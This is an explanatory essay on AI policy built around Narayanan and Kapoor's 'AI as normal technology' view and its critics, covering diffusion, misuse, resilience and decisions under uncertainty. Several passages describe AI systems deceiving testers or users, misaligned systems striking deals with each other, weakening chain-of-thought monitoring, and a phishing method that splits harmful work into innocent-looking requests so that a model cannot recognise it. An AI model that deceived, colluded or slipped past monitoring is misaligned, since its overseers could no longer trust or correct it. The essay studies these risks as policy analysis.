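# AI Policy Based on the View of AI as a Normal Technology

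## What the normal-technology view claims and what policies it recommends

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence is a general-purpose technology like electricity and the internet, with uses in nearly every industry. On this view, its effects will be large but will take decades to spread, and people can keep it under control through ordinary engineering, law and markets. The phrase comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published in April by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University, where Sayash Kapoor is a doctoral candidate. Ezra Klein called the essay "extremely influential" when he introduced Narayanan in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

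Narayanan and Kapoor argue against the view that AI will become a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, and either solve humanity's problems or escape its control. They think the idea of superintelligence is incoherent as usually stated, because humans also become more capable as their tools improve. The disagreement matters because the two views call for conflicting policies. If an uncontrollable superintelligence is coming, it makes sense to let only a few closely monitored organizations control the most powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about that concentration of control, and about inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, which are harms that people do to one another with AI's help.

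"AI as Normal Technology" uses the word "normal" in three senses. It describes present AI as a tool, not a humanlike mind. It predicts that AI's effects will follow patterns familiar from earlier technologies for the foreseeable future. It also argues that people can and should stay in charge of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policy nor a scientific breakthrough.

Because the view includes policy advice, its predictions are harder to test. If AI turns out badly, a defender can always answer that governments ignored the advice. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor made some claims that events could refute. For instance, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained teams of people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They present their overall view as the median outcome and attach no probabilities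 to it. They leave out military AI. They also don't say what follows once AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, because they think nobody can know.

A normal technology can still have surprising effects. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that most observers had not expected AI companions to become popular or flattering chatbots to harm some users psychologically, and that the election manipulation many people had predicted had not happened. They concluded that policymakers should get better at reacting to surprises and rely less on forecasts.

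### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

The prediction of slow change rests on distinguishing four processes that people often group together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation is making products from those methods. Adoption is a person, team or firm deciding to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, and for a disruptive technology it may require firms to reorganize and legislatures to change the law.

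Different factors limit each stage. Invention depends on computing power, money, and researchers' willingness to leave fashionable ideas for unfashionable ones. Innovation requires turning a system that can do a task into one that does it reliably. Much of the knowledge a product needs is also tacit, held by an organization's staff but not written down. Adoption takes time because people have to change their habits, even when a product is free and becomes available to everyone on the same day. Diffusion is slower still because it depends on how quickly institutions change.

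The normal-technology view uses electricity as its historical model. In Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, the invention stage covers the discovery of the principles of electromagnetism and the choice between alternating and direct current. The long delay came afterwards, in the factories. Drawing on the work of Paul A. David, Narayanan and Kapoor note that for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, electric dynamos were widespread but their benefits did not appear in productivity statistics. Inertia was part of the reason, but factory owners who looked into electric power also found that it did not save them much. The gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around the logic of the production line. The new layout required new ways of organizing work and controlling processes,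 which firms could find only by experiment, industry by industry. Workers also gained autonomy, so employers had to hire and train differently, and a better dynamo would have done very little to speed up these changes.

So the argument does not depend on AI progress stalling. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025 and interest in the essay rose, Narayanan and Kapoor told their new readers that they had misunderstood it. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities improve quickly. By the same reasoning, their view should be tested against evidence of how AI is used, not against laboratory breakthroughs.

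One precedent cannot settle how another technology will behave, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat the pattern as a default that holds unless specific evidence contradicts it. A critic could cite as such evidence that a sufficiently capable AI system might redesign a factory, which no dynamo could do. They reply that the important limits lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. That reply is persuasive where progress has to wait for trials on patients or a change in the law, but less so for work done entirely on computers. Narayanan told an audience in July 2026 that software engineers and AI researchers were the first to face the question of how to adapt.

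### Why slow diffusion does not protect anyone from attackers

Slow diffusion is not why Narayanan and Kapoor are calm about AI's dangers, though many readers assume it explains that as well as their calm about jobs. They said so in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson had praised their original essay and granted that the economy looked much as the essay would lead one to expect, with average growth and unemployment under 5 percent. But he was not convinced about danger, and thought AI might justify extraordinary rules against selling products that are too dangerous.

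Misuse is harm that a person does on purpose with AI's help, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or trying to make a biological weapon. A hospital that wants to benefit from AI must buy products, retrain staff and satisfy regulators, while a person attacking it does not have to do any of that. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this point and base their case about misuse on the offense-defense balance, which is whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more in a given field. A program that finds flaws in software lets a criminal exploit them, but it also lets the software's owner repair them first. They think defenders can usually gain the advantage if governments and firms invest in defense. They do not think this happens by itself, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as places at real risk.

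Evidence for the first argument is therefore not evidence for the second. Steady employment figures, for example, cannot show that a power grid is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in the guide that a reader could coherently accept their economics and reject their views on safety, and Thompson more or less did so.

### Loss of control

Misalignment differs from misuse in that nobody intends harm. A misaligned AI system acts against the intent of its developers or users, usually because they did not fully specify what they wanted. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system.

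The classic illustration is a thought experiment about an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so the system gathers them and eventually turns the things people need to live into paperclips. This outcome requires a badly specified goal and a system capable enough to resist correction, but not malice.

Two further worries make the story seem more plausible to those who fear it. The first is deception. A system might behave well while people are testing it and differently once it has the power to get away with it. Prospect reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of imminent superintelligence, has described cases in which current systems appear to lie to their users knowingly, against both their instructions and the aims of their training. The second worry is recursive self-improvement,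 in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do it faster. People might then have very little time to notice and correct a mistake. Thompson cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of reaching recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60 percent. By November 2026, the blogger Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, thought that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but also that they might not.

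According to Sinha (2026), *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, these fears have come to the front of public debate at least once a year since 2023. They surged in September 2026 after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned over the danger that AI might wipe out humanity before 2030.

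Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They would prevent capable systems from gaining power by limiting what those systems can access and do, instead of relying on them to have the right goals. They also argue that the paperclip story misdescribes how organizations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a system with a consequential decision. They regard deception as an engineering problem and think AI itself can help people detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

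This reasoning applies best to a bank or hospital that buys a system from someone else and tries it on small tasks first. It applies less well to the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). The developer can use the model before any outsider has seen it, and may be the only judge of how much testing is enough.

### The policy program

If the benefits and harms of AI both arise when people use it, policy should focus on that use. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a five-part program on this basis.

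- Governments should make resilience, the capacity to withstand harm, limit it and recover, their main protection against catastrophe, with much of the defense downstream of the AI model, in places such as email filters and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.
- Regulators should attach most rules to what people use AI for, sector by sector, and ask little of the models themselves beyond transparency.
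- Policymakers should treat better evidence as a goal in its own right, and so pay for research on risks, require reports of failures and protect whistleblowers.
- Governments should help useful adoption along through training, open data and clear law, and should compensate people who lose by it.
- Governments should reject nonproliferation, licensing and pauses.

Nonproliferation is any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Examples include export controls on chips, licensing regimes that require a company to get the government's permission before building or releasing a model, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, run and modify. An open-weight model cannot be recalled once it is released, which is why advocates of nonproliferation want to prevent its release and why Narayanan and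 Kapoor doubt that the policy can last. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that the cost keeps falling.

A pause would go further and halt the development of more capable models for a time. In remarks published by O'Reilly, Narayanan said that safety does not require "any extraordinary steps like pausing AI or banning open source AI." He and Kapoor later defined "extraordinary" more exactly, as a spectrum. A government measure is more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They regard chip export controls, for example, as a modest intervention on which reasonable people can differ.

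The policy recommendations rest on different arguments. The case for helping adoption follows from the diffusion argument, since a technology that spreads slowly may need a push. The diffusion argument gives little support to the case against licensing frontier models, so someone convinced by the electrification example could still favor licensing. The case against licensing depends on the offense-defense argument and the claim that restrictions would not hold for long.

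### From AI Snake Oil to STABL

Narayanan and Kapoor came to this subject as debunkers. Their newsletter and 2024 book, both called *AI Snake Oil*, dealt with what AI of the time could and could not do. The response to the 2025 essay persuaded them to turn to the medium-term future. In September 2025 they renamed the newsletter after the essay, published the guide to clear up misreadings, and announced that they were expanding the argument into a book for 2027. The reply to Thompson followed in May 2026. On November 10, 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani announced a nonprofit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL).

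Over those months, they came to treat recursive self-improvement as a possible exception to their framework. The 2025 guide said the field was "nowhere close" to it and that the framework would still hold if it happened, because the bottlenecks lie outside the AI system. In July 2026, Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

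In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out STABL's research agenda, which starts with the question of how to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. Their policy advice has hardly changed. They still call resilience the most neglected defense and still expect highly capable models to be widely available. They have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, and they plan to repeat the tests regularly as the models improve. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

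## How the program chooses policies when experts disagree about catastrophe

Governments have to make AI policy before anyone knows whether the normal-technology view is right. In Part IV of their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this creates a dilemma, because letting only a few organizations control the most powerful AI might contain a superintelligence but would do harm if AI is normal, partly by leaving many products dependent on the same few models. They doubt that evidence will reconcile the two sides, which differ in their values as well as their predictions. They don't think compromise will work either, because some measures, such as transparency, help whichever view is right and need no compromise, while others help if one view is right but do damage if the other is.

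### The expected-value calculation

A common way to decide under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the policy with the highest total. Suppose a licensing rule for frontier models leaves society worse off by c if AI is normal and better off by b if it is not. If p is the probability that AI is not normal, the expected benefit of the rule is pb − (1 − p)c, which is positive whenever p is greater than c/(b + c).

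Suppose, purely for illustration, that c is 1 and b is 99, which makes the threshold 1 percent. Someone who puts p at 0.1 percent expects the rule to do a net harm of 0.9, and someone who puts it at 10 percent expects a net gain of 9. By this calculation, the first person should vote against the rule and the second should vote for it, even though they disagree only about p.

Real estimates differ by at least this much. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), a newsletter essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, discusses the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave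 figures too close to zero to see on the graph. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, with money at stake, and few changed their minds. Extinction by 2100 is a narrower event than AI turning out not to be a normal technology, but if the example used these two medians anyway, the experts would choose licensing and the superforecasters would not.

Averaging the estimates doesn't remove the problem. If three people estimate 0.1, 0.5 and 10 percent, their mean is about 3.5 percent, which favors the license, but their median is 0.5 percent, which doesn't. Bates argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, that "means are misleading" when estimates span several orders of magnitude. That is a fair objection to using the mean to describe what most people believe. The mean is the right number for this decision, because the expected loss rises in proportion to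 p, but only if the three people deserve equal weight, and nobody has a good way to assign the weights.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the inputs

A forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by pointing to a record of similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Car insurers do this, and their estimates might vary by about 20 percent depending on which past drivers they use. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal, who shares their doubts about the data, considers counting deaths from AI so far, as analysts do for terrorism. There are too few to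 show a trend, and any trend would describe today's systems, not the ones people fear.

A forecaster can also reason from a model of how the event happens. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. The closest equivalent for AI is an attempt to estimate how much computing a humanlike system would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain. Even if that assumption were sound, the estimate would not show whether people could control such a system.

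That leaves personal judgment, but even an excellent record on elections and wars cannot show that a forecaster isn't overstating the risk of a rare catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this by comparing two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it. The second does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so greatly exaggerates very rare dangers. The first is better, but to be 95 percent sure of seeing that in their scores, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another. This is because the two differ on only about one question in a hundred, and by so little that chance hides the difference.

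Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to putting a probability on a unique event, and they accept forecasts of narrower milestones such as test scores or economic effects. But they treat bias unevenly. They list reasons why forecasters may overestimate the danger, such as the tendency of people who expect AI to change the world to become AI researchers. They set aside reasons for underestimation because they think anyone who wants to restrict freedom carries the burden of proof. That may be a good political rule, but it is not evidence of whether the forecasts are too high or too low.

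The other two quantities are just as uncertain. In the example, if b is 999 instead of 99, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent, and if b is 9, it rises to 10 percent. Some people value all future human lives so highly that b becomes practically infinite, and then any p above zero justifies any finite sacrifice. The blogger oliviahelens comes close to this view in *AI is Not Normal Technology* by arguing that the possible impact is so large that it dwarfs the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell makes it rational to believe in God.

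They also think that b could be negative. If licensing makes a catastrophe more likely, for instance by leaving everyone dependent on a few models, then no value of p can justify it. This belief supports their conclusion much better than the doubts about p do, but it is also a forecast. In a comment on their essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh L. Englander argued that it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would probably increase the risk if forecasts are so unreliable. Englander was not sure that governments should restrict AI development, but held that uncertainty alone doesn't settle the question.

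A related reply is that a government's decision implies a probability even if the government refuses to state one. If c is 1 and b is 99, a government that declines to license is acting as if p were under 1 percent. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives the sharpest version of this reply. It objects to the "paradoxical assumption" that someone who is sufficiently uncertain should "act as if you're certain that it's safe."

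This is right about the consequences, since the public bears the same risk whether or not an official has written down an estimate of it. But it doesn't show that the official must have made a hidden estimate. A judge who throws out illegally obtained evidence is following a rule about what the state may do, not estimating that the defendant is probably innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor want a similar kind of rule for AI.

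### Speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, so the 2 percent reflected the astronomers' ignorance, which further observations removed. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent, the number mostly reflects choices and accidents that haven't happened yet, so more observation is unlikely to settle it.

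AI Futures Project thinks the distinction is incoherent, because forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the lower and upper quartiles for a nuclear war before 2050 were 16 and 40 percent, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would give 0 or 100 percent in both cases. AI Futures Project admits that AI is harder to forecast, but regards this as a difference of degree. oliviahelens accepts the distinction but puts AI on the same side as nuclear war, because the outcome depends on billions of decisions about how to use AI and on people who will deliberately abuse it.

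Both sides are partly right. Researchers could plausibly find out whether a given training method produces systems that resist correction, but they can't find out in the same way whether a company in a hurry will use that method. The asteroid is a comforting example because astronomers knew they had until 2032 and could study it without bringing it closer. But nobody knows the corresponding date for AI, and some of the most informative experiments may require building the more capable system first.

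Even if the distinction holds up, it doesn't settle what to do about a speculative risk. AI Futures Project cites a March 3, 2020, column by the economist Tyler Cowen about two ways of thinking about COVID-19. "Growthers" extrapolated from the spread of the virus in Wuhan. "Base-raters" replied that a global disaster required several things nobody had yet shown, and that the world usually doesn't change very fast. AI Futures Project concedes that other scares came to nothing, and gives the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a possible example. It asks only that people act on their best guess instead of waiting for certainty that may come too late.

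The pandemic is a good argument against doing nothing, but Narayanan and Kapoor recommend preparing. In February 2020, the equivalent of their program would have been to stock up on masks and build testing laboratories while keeping the borders open. Whether that would have been enough depends on how well the preparations would have worked, and a definition of "speculative" can't settle that question.

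### Robustness, pluralism and justification

Narayanan and Kapoor offer principles to use in place of expected value. Policymakers should prefer robust policies, which still help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. They should also practice value pluralism, choosing policies that people with very different values can accept. The state should not justify limits on people's freedom with controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

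Political philosophers call this last idea public justification. It explains why Narayanan and Kapoor treat licenses so differently from research grants, even when both address the same danger. A government that bans open-weight models has to explain to people who benefit from them why they should give them up for a danger that may not exist, while funding better defenses doesn't restrict anyone's freedom to build. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the scholars who opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill did so because they thought the state was overstepping its authority.

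But people can reasonably reject exposure to danger as well as restrictions. A company denied a license can complain that the state acted on a belief it doesn't share, and so can someone who fears a catastrophe when the state lets the company go ahead. The principle settles the dispute only if one presumes in favor of the company's freedom. Liberal governments often do, but they also make drug companies and nuclear plant operators prove safety in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people had already seen poisonings and radiation injuries when those rules came in. The argument would then return to how much evidence of harm a government should wait for.

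The robustness test also changed between its two versions. The 2024 essay called for policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Englander wondered whether the policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. The 2025 version is better on this point because it requires a policy to hold up if its assumptions are wrong in either direction, including the assumption that AI is normal.

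### Four groups of resilience measures

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals for resilience into four groups. They call the first three "no regret" policies, meaning they would help no matter what AI turns out to be.

| Group | Examples | Effect if AI is not normal, according to Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press, democratic institutions and fair labor markets | Still helps |
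| Building the capacity to respond | Research on risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government, international cooperation | Still helps |
| Protecting against AI harms | Early-warning systems, reports of failures, protection for whistleblowers, incentives for defenders to adopt AI | Still helps |
| Spreading AI and authority more widely | Open models, competition, wide access to AI for defense, several regulators instead of one | May make a superintelligence harder to control |

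The first three groups do well on the pluralist test because people who reject the premises accept many of the measures. AI Futures Project supports transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation, and describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies." oliviahelens thinks their policy conclusions may be correct because AI is *not* normal, since an unprecedented technology makes it more urgent that defenders keep up with their adversaries. On that view, the case for resilience doesn't depend on the electricity analogy. But oliviahelens also wants the United States and the West to keep control over the direction of AI, which is hard to reconcile with releasing the best models to everyone.

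Encouraging defenders to adopt AI, one of the policies in the third group, is a no-regret policy only if the AI does what the defenders want. AI Futures Project points out that there is no defense if the attacker's and defender's systems are both misaligned, and in its scenario the American and Chinese systems make a deal with each other. A power company takes on much less risk if it uses such a system to look for flaws, with engineers checking each repair, than if it puts the system in charge of its network.

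The fourth group fails the 2025 robustness test. Narayanan and Kapoor practically concede this when they warn that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, yet they recommend that policymakers "cautiously" pursue them anyway. The best defense of that advice is that the opposite policy also fails the test, because having fewer open models and less competition would do harm if AI is normal. Their recommendation therefore rests on their judgment that AI will probably be normal, together with the presumption in favor of freedom. A reader who thinks that judgment is badly wrong has no reason to accept the fourth group, even if they like the other three.

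AI Futures Project also doubts that spreading AI widely leaves a government better able to respond to surprises. It asks whether officials who suddenly needed to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups would rather deal with a few large banks or thousands of cryptocurrencies. The comparison holds for any response that requires stopping something, but it doesn't address the point about shared flaws, since a society that uses many different models is less likely to see all of them fail at once. Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" for both the ability to absorb a shock and the ability to react to it, and open models may improve the first while weakening the second.

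These measures also differ in how easily a government could reverse them. A legislature can merge several regulators into one, but it can't recall an open-weight model that has been released. It therefore seems more cautious to start with the measures that a later government could undo.

### What it takes to change course

Narayanan and Kapoor attach a condition to the fourth group: policymakers should improve their readiness to "change course if the trajectory of AI changes." Extending the earlier example shows how much this condition matters. Suppose the government waits until it learns whether AI is normal, and imposes the license only if it is not. It then loses nothing if AI is normal, but saves only a smaller amount, d, if AI is not normal, because it acted late. With the same illustrative numbers, waiting is better than licensing now whenever p is below 1/(100 − d).

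If a late license would still save 90 of the original 99, everyone who puts p below 10 percent should prefer to wait. If it would save only 50, the threshold falls to 2 percent, and if it would save nothing, it returns to 1 percent. So two people who disagree a hundredfold about the danger could still agree to wait, provided they both trusted the government to notice the change and act effectively. Steps that can't be undone, such as the release of a very capable open-weight model, strengthen the case for precaution because they reduce what a later change of course could save.

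Restrictions can also be hard to undo. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticizes the head of Anthropic for wanting transparency rules first and binding rules later. The writer grants that laws are hard to repeal but still thinks this sequence is too slow for someone who expects "powerful AI" within a year or two.

A government can change course only if someone has decided in advance what would count as a changed trajectory. Narayanan and Kapoor did not define this in 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they allowed that parts of their framework might eventually need revision, but said that nobody can meaningfully anticipate or prepare for this. Their position in November 2026 is more practical. Kapoor and colleagues want to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement to get early warnings, and they grant that slowing the pace of change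 can provide valuable time.

Someone also has to be able to see the signs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to materialize when people deploy AI, which suggests watching how hospitals, banks and criminals use it. But the incidents of summer 2026 began before deployment. According to *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026), badly designed experiments with unreleased models at AI companies led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies may also be becoming less able to see the signs themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that one of the main ways to check on advanced models, reading the reasoning they write out as they work, is becoming less reliable (Fortune, 2026).

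Observers looking at the same months can also disagree about whether the trajectory has changed. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) reports the evaluation group METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI does more of the work. She also quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, on "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. Kapoor and his colleagues can point to their own tests, in which AI agents failed at open-ended research. Without an agreed threshold, the dispute about p becomes a dispute about whether the moment has come.

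Then the government needs the power to act. Lawmakers have proposed "kill switches" that would let someone shut down an AI system, but Frazier (2026) finds in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. A government that starts answering those questions only after the warning arrives will have a small d.

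OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) divides AI policy in a way that resembles a ready-made plan for changing course. It describes "two schools of thought." In the first, AI is like "normal technology" and conventional policy should work. OpenAI puts AI at roughly its late-2025 capability level in this category, and wants minimal new regulatory burdens on most developers, open-source models and almost all uses. In the second, superintelligence develops and spreads at a speed humanity has never seen. OpenAI says governments should then do most of the same things, but AI companies will probably also need to work closely with the executive branch and with agencies in several countries, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. It calls resilience essential "in either scenario."

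In the Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor ask what to do when we can't tell which view is right, whereas OpenAI assigns the AI of 2025 to one view and allows that later systems may fit the other. Its statement doesn't specify a capability level at which policy should switch. OpenAI also expects little from ordinary regulation in the second scenario, reasoning that a change too fast for society to adapt to would be too fast for typical rules as well. OpenAI would have to obey those rules, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion.

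The two camps came closer to a usable condition in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, which Kapoor and others published in Asterisk Magazine that same month. Their joint recommendations include independent audits, enough government capacity to track AI progress, and preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement. The last would give a government something definite to look for, but only if its inspectors could see what AI companies do with their models before release.

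## Resilience as the main defense against misuse and accidents

Under the program, governments would hold off on restricting AI until they have better evidence, so Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience to limit the damage in the meantime. Their Knight Institute essay takes the concept from the 2017 article *Resilience*, in which Marchant and Stevens, two legal scholars at Arizona State University, compare four ways to govern a new technology.

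### Four ways to govern a new technology

Marchant and Stevens classify each tool by when it acts and by whether it lets people go ahead with the technology by default.

| Tool | When it acts | Default | Where Marchant and Stevens think it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before harm | Permit | A new chemical |
| Precaution | Before harm | Prohibit | Making a flu virus more contagious |
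| Liability | After harm | Prohibit | A self-driving car accident |
| Resilience | After harm | Permit | Artificial intelligence |

In risk analysis, an agency estimates how likely and how serious a harm is, then requires measures that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This works for most new chemicals because laboratories know how to test them. But an agency can't estimate a danger nobody has thought of, and the method works badly when the data have gaps. For example, estimates of the risk from dioxins and furans, two families of toxic chemicals, can differ 1,600-fold depending on the assumptions, even when based on the same experiments.

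A precautionary policy bans a technology until its developer shows that it is safe. Marchant and Stevens complain that supporters of precaution have never settled how much evidence of danger should trigger the ban or how much evidence of safety should end it. Such policies also tend not to account for what people lose while a useful technology stays off the market.

Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it. It applies only to harms that have happened, and it gives manufacturers a reason to be careful. But a person whose lungs were damaged by carbon nanotubes might never find out which company made the nanotubes, or the company might be bankrupt. Asbestos is the standard warning, since no court award could make up for the deaths of the workers who breathed it.

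Resilience means expecting some harm and preparing to limit it. In Marchant and Stevens's example, a local power company hit by a storm is resilient if few households lose power and it quickly reconnects those that do. For new technologies, their tools include monitoring products after sale, recalls, backup systems, stockpiles, and laws that expire unless the legislature renews them. They assigned AI to the resilience category in 2017 because they considered the danger of a superintelligence "diffuse and distant" and the benefits of AI large.

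Narayanan and Kapoor agree that nobody can establish most of AI's risks before people use it, but they define resilience more broadly than Marchant and Stevens do. For Marchant and Stevens, resilience consists of measures planned in advance that take effect only after something has gone wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also include measures that keep a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model or a sudden improvement in attackers' capabilities, from causing harm. Under the narrower definition, a spam filter or a check on DNA orders would be prevention rather than resilience.

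The broader definition makes the program more plausible because it includes a lot of ordinary prevention. But it also loses part of the advantage Marchant and Stevens claimed for resilience, which is that resilience responds to real harms rather than guesses. For example, someone has to imagine a biological attack before anyone will build a system to screen for one.

Marchant and Stevens recommend combining all four tools. They think that good resilience measures reduce the need for precaution, but that the case for it is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible. So even under their approach, how much precaution AI needs depends partly on how good the defenses are.

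### How a phishing attack gets past the model

Phishing means tricking people into giving up passwords or other access, usually by email. In an attack of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor describe, a criminal writes a program that sends an AI model a series of requests. The program might first request a summary of what a company's employees have posted about themselves online, then a list of those who mention a recent business trip, and then a friendly email reminding a traveler to file expenses through a link. The link leads to a fake login page, and when someone types in a password, the program uses it to enter the company's network.

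A travel agency or a marketing firm could have made any of those requests. The harm comes from how the criminal's program combines them, and the model has no access to that program. A model strict enough to stop the criminal would also refuse many honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that training models to refuse can't be the main defense.

A developer could give the model more context, such as the user's browsing history, to help it judge the user's intentions. This would violate least privilege, a basic rule of computer security under which a program gets access only to what it needs. It would also create a new collection of private data for criminals to steal. Narayanan and Kapoor still think it is worth training models to refuse harmful requests, because refusals hinder casual wrongdoers.

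"AI as Normal Technology" argues for putting most of the protection against phishing downstream, where the emails have to arrive. Email filters look for suspicious patterns, browsers block known malicious sites, and operating systems prevent unauthorized access. Companies can also train employees to recognize phishing. These defenses developed over decades against human attackers, and they work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

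AI can also strengthen defenses. *Project Glasswing*, a progress report Anthropic published in May 2026, describes how one of the company's models helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made phone calls posing as someone else. This later check prevented the theft even though the email account was already compromised.

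The argument is very strong for a polite email and weaker for a request whose dangerous use is obvious, such as one for a working program that breaks into a particular kind of server. A security tester might need that program too, but an AI company can get context the model lacks by checking who the customer is. Anthropic does this in its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. Such checks can't stop someone who runs an open-weight model at home, but they give companies an option besides refusing everyone or helping everyone.

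### Why layers multiply, and when they stop

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an email filter catches 90 percent of phishing messages. Employees ignore 80 percent of those that arrive, the browser blocks 80 percent of the fake pages they try to open, and a second login step defeats 75 percent of the stolen passwords. Out of 1,000 messages, 100 reach an inbox, 20 get a click, 4 produce a password and 1 lets the attacker in. The chance that a message succeeds is the product of the shares that each layer lets through:

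0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.001

Now suppose that AI lets the attacker send ten times as many messages of the same quality. The company can get back to about one break-in if each of the four layers cuts the share of messages it lets through by 44 percent, because 0.56 to the fourth power is about 0.1. No single defense has to become ten times better, which is the strongest argument for spreading investment across many defenses.

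The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that in 1 percent of attempts, one flaw lets the attacker through every layer, perhaps because the company bought its filter, browser and login system from the same vendor. The chance of success is then 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.001), or about 1.1 percent, which is about eleven times the 0.1 percent for independent layers. Adding a fifth product from the same vendor would hardly help. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s as a real case of this kind of dependence.

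Attackers also look for ways to get past several defenses at once. A criminal can test drafts of a phishing email against a copy of the filter until one gets through, and an email that fools the filter may be more likely to fool the employee as well. A company that multiplies the failure rates from separate tests will therefore usually underestimate its risk.

Accidents are in one respect easier to defend against than misuse, because a faulty program doesn't search for gaps in defenses. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in stock prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading during extreme price swings even if no one yet knows which program went wrong.

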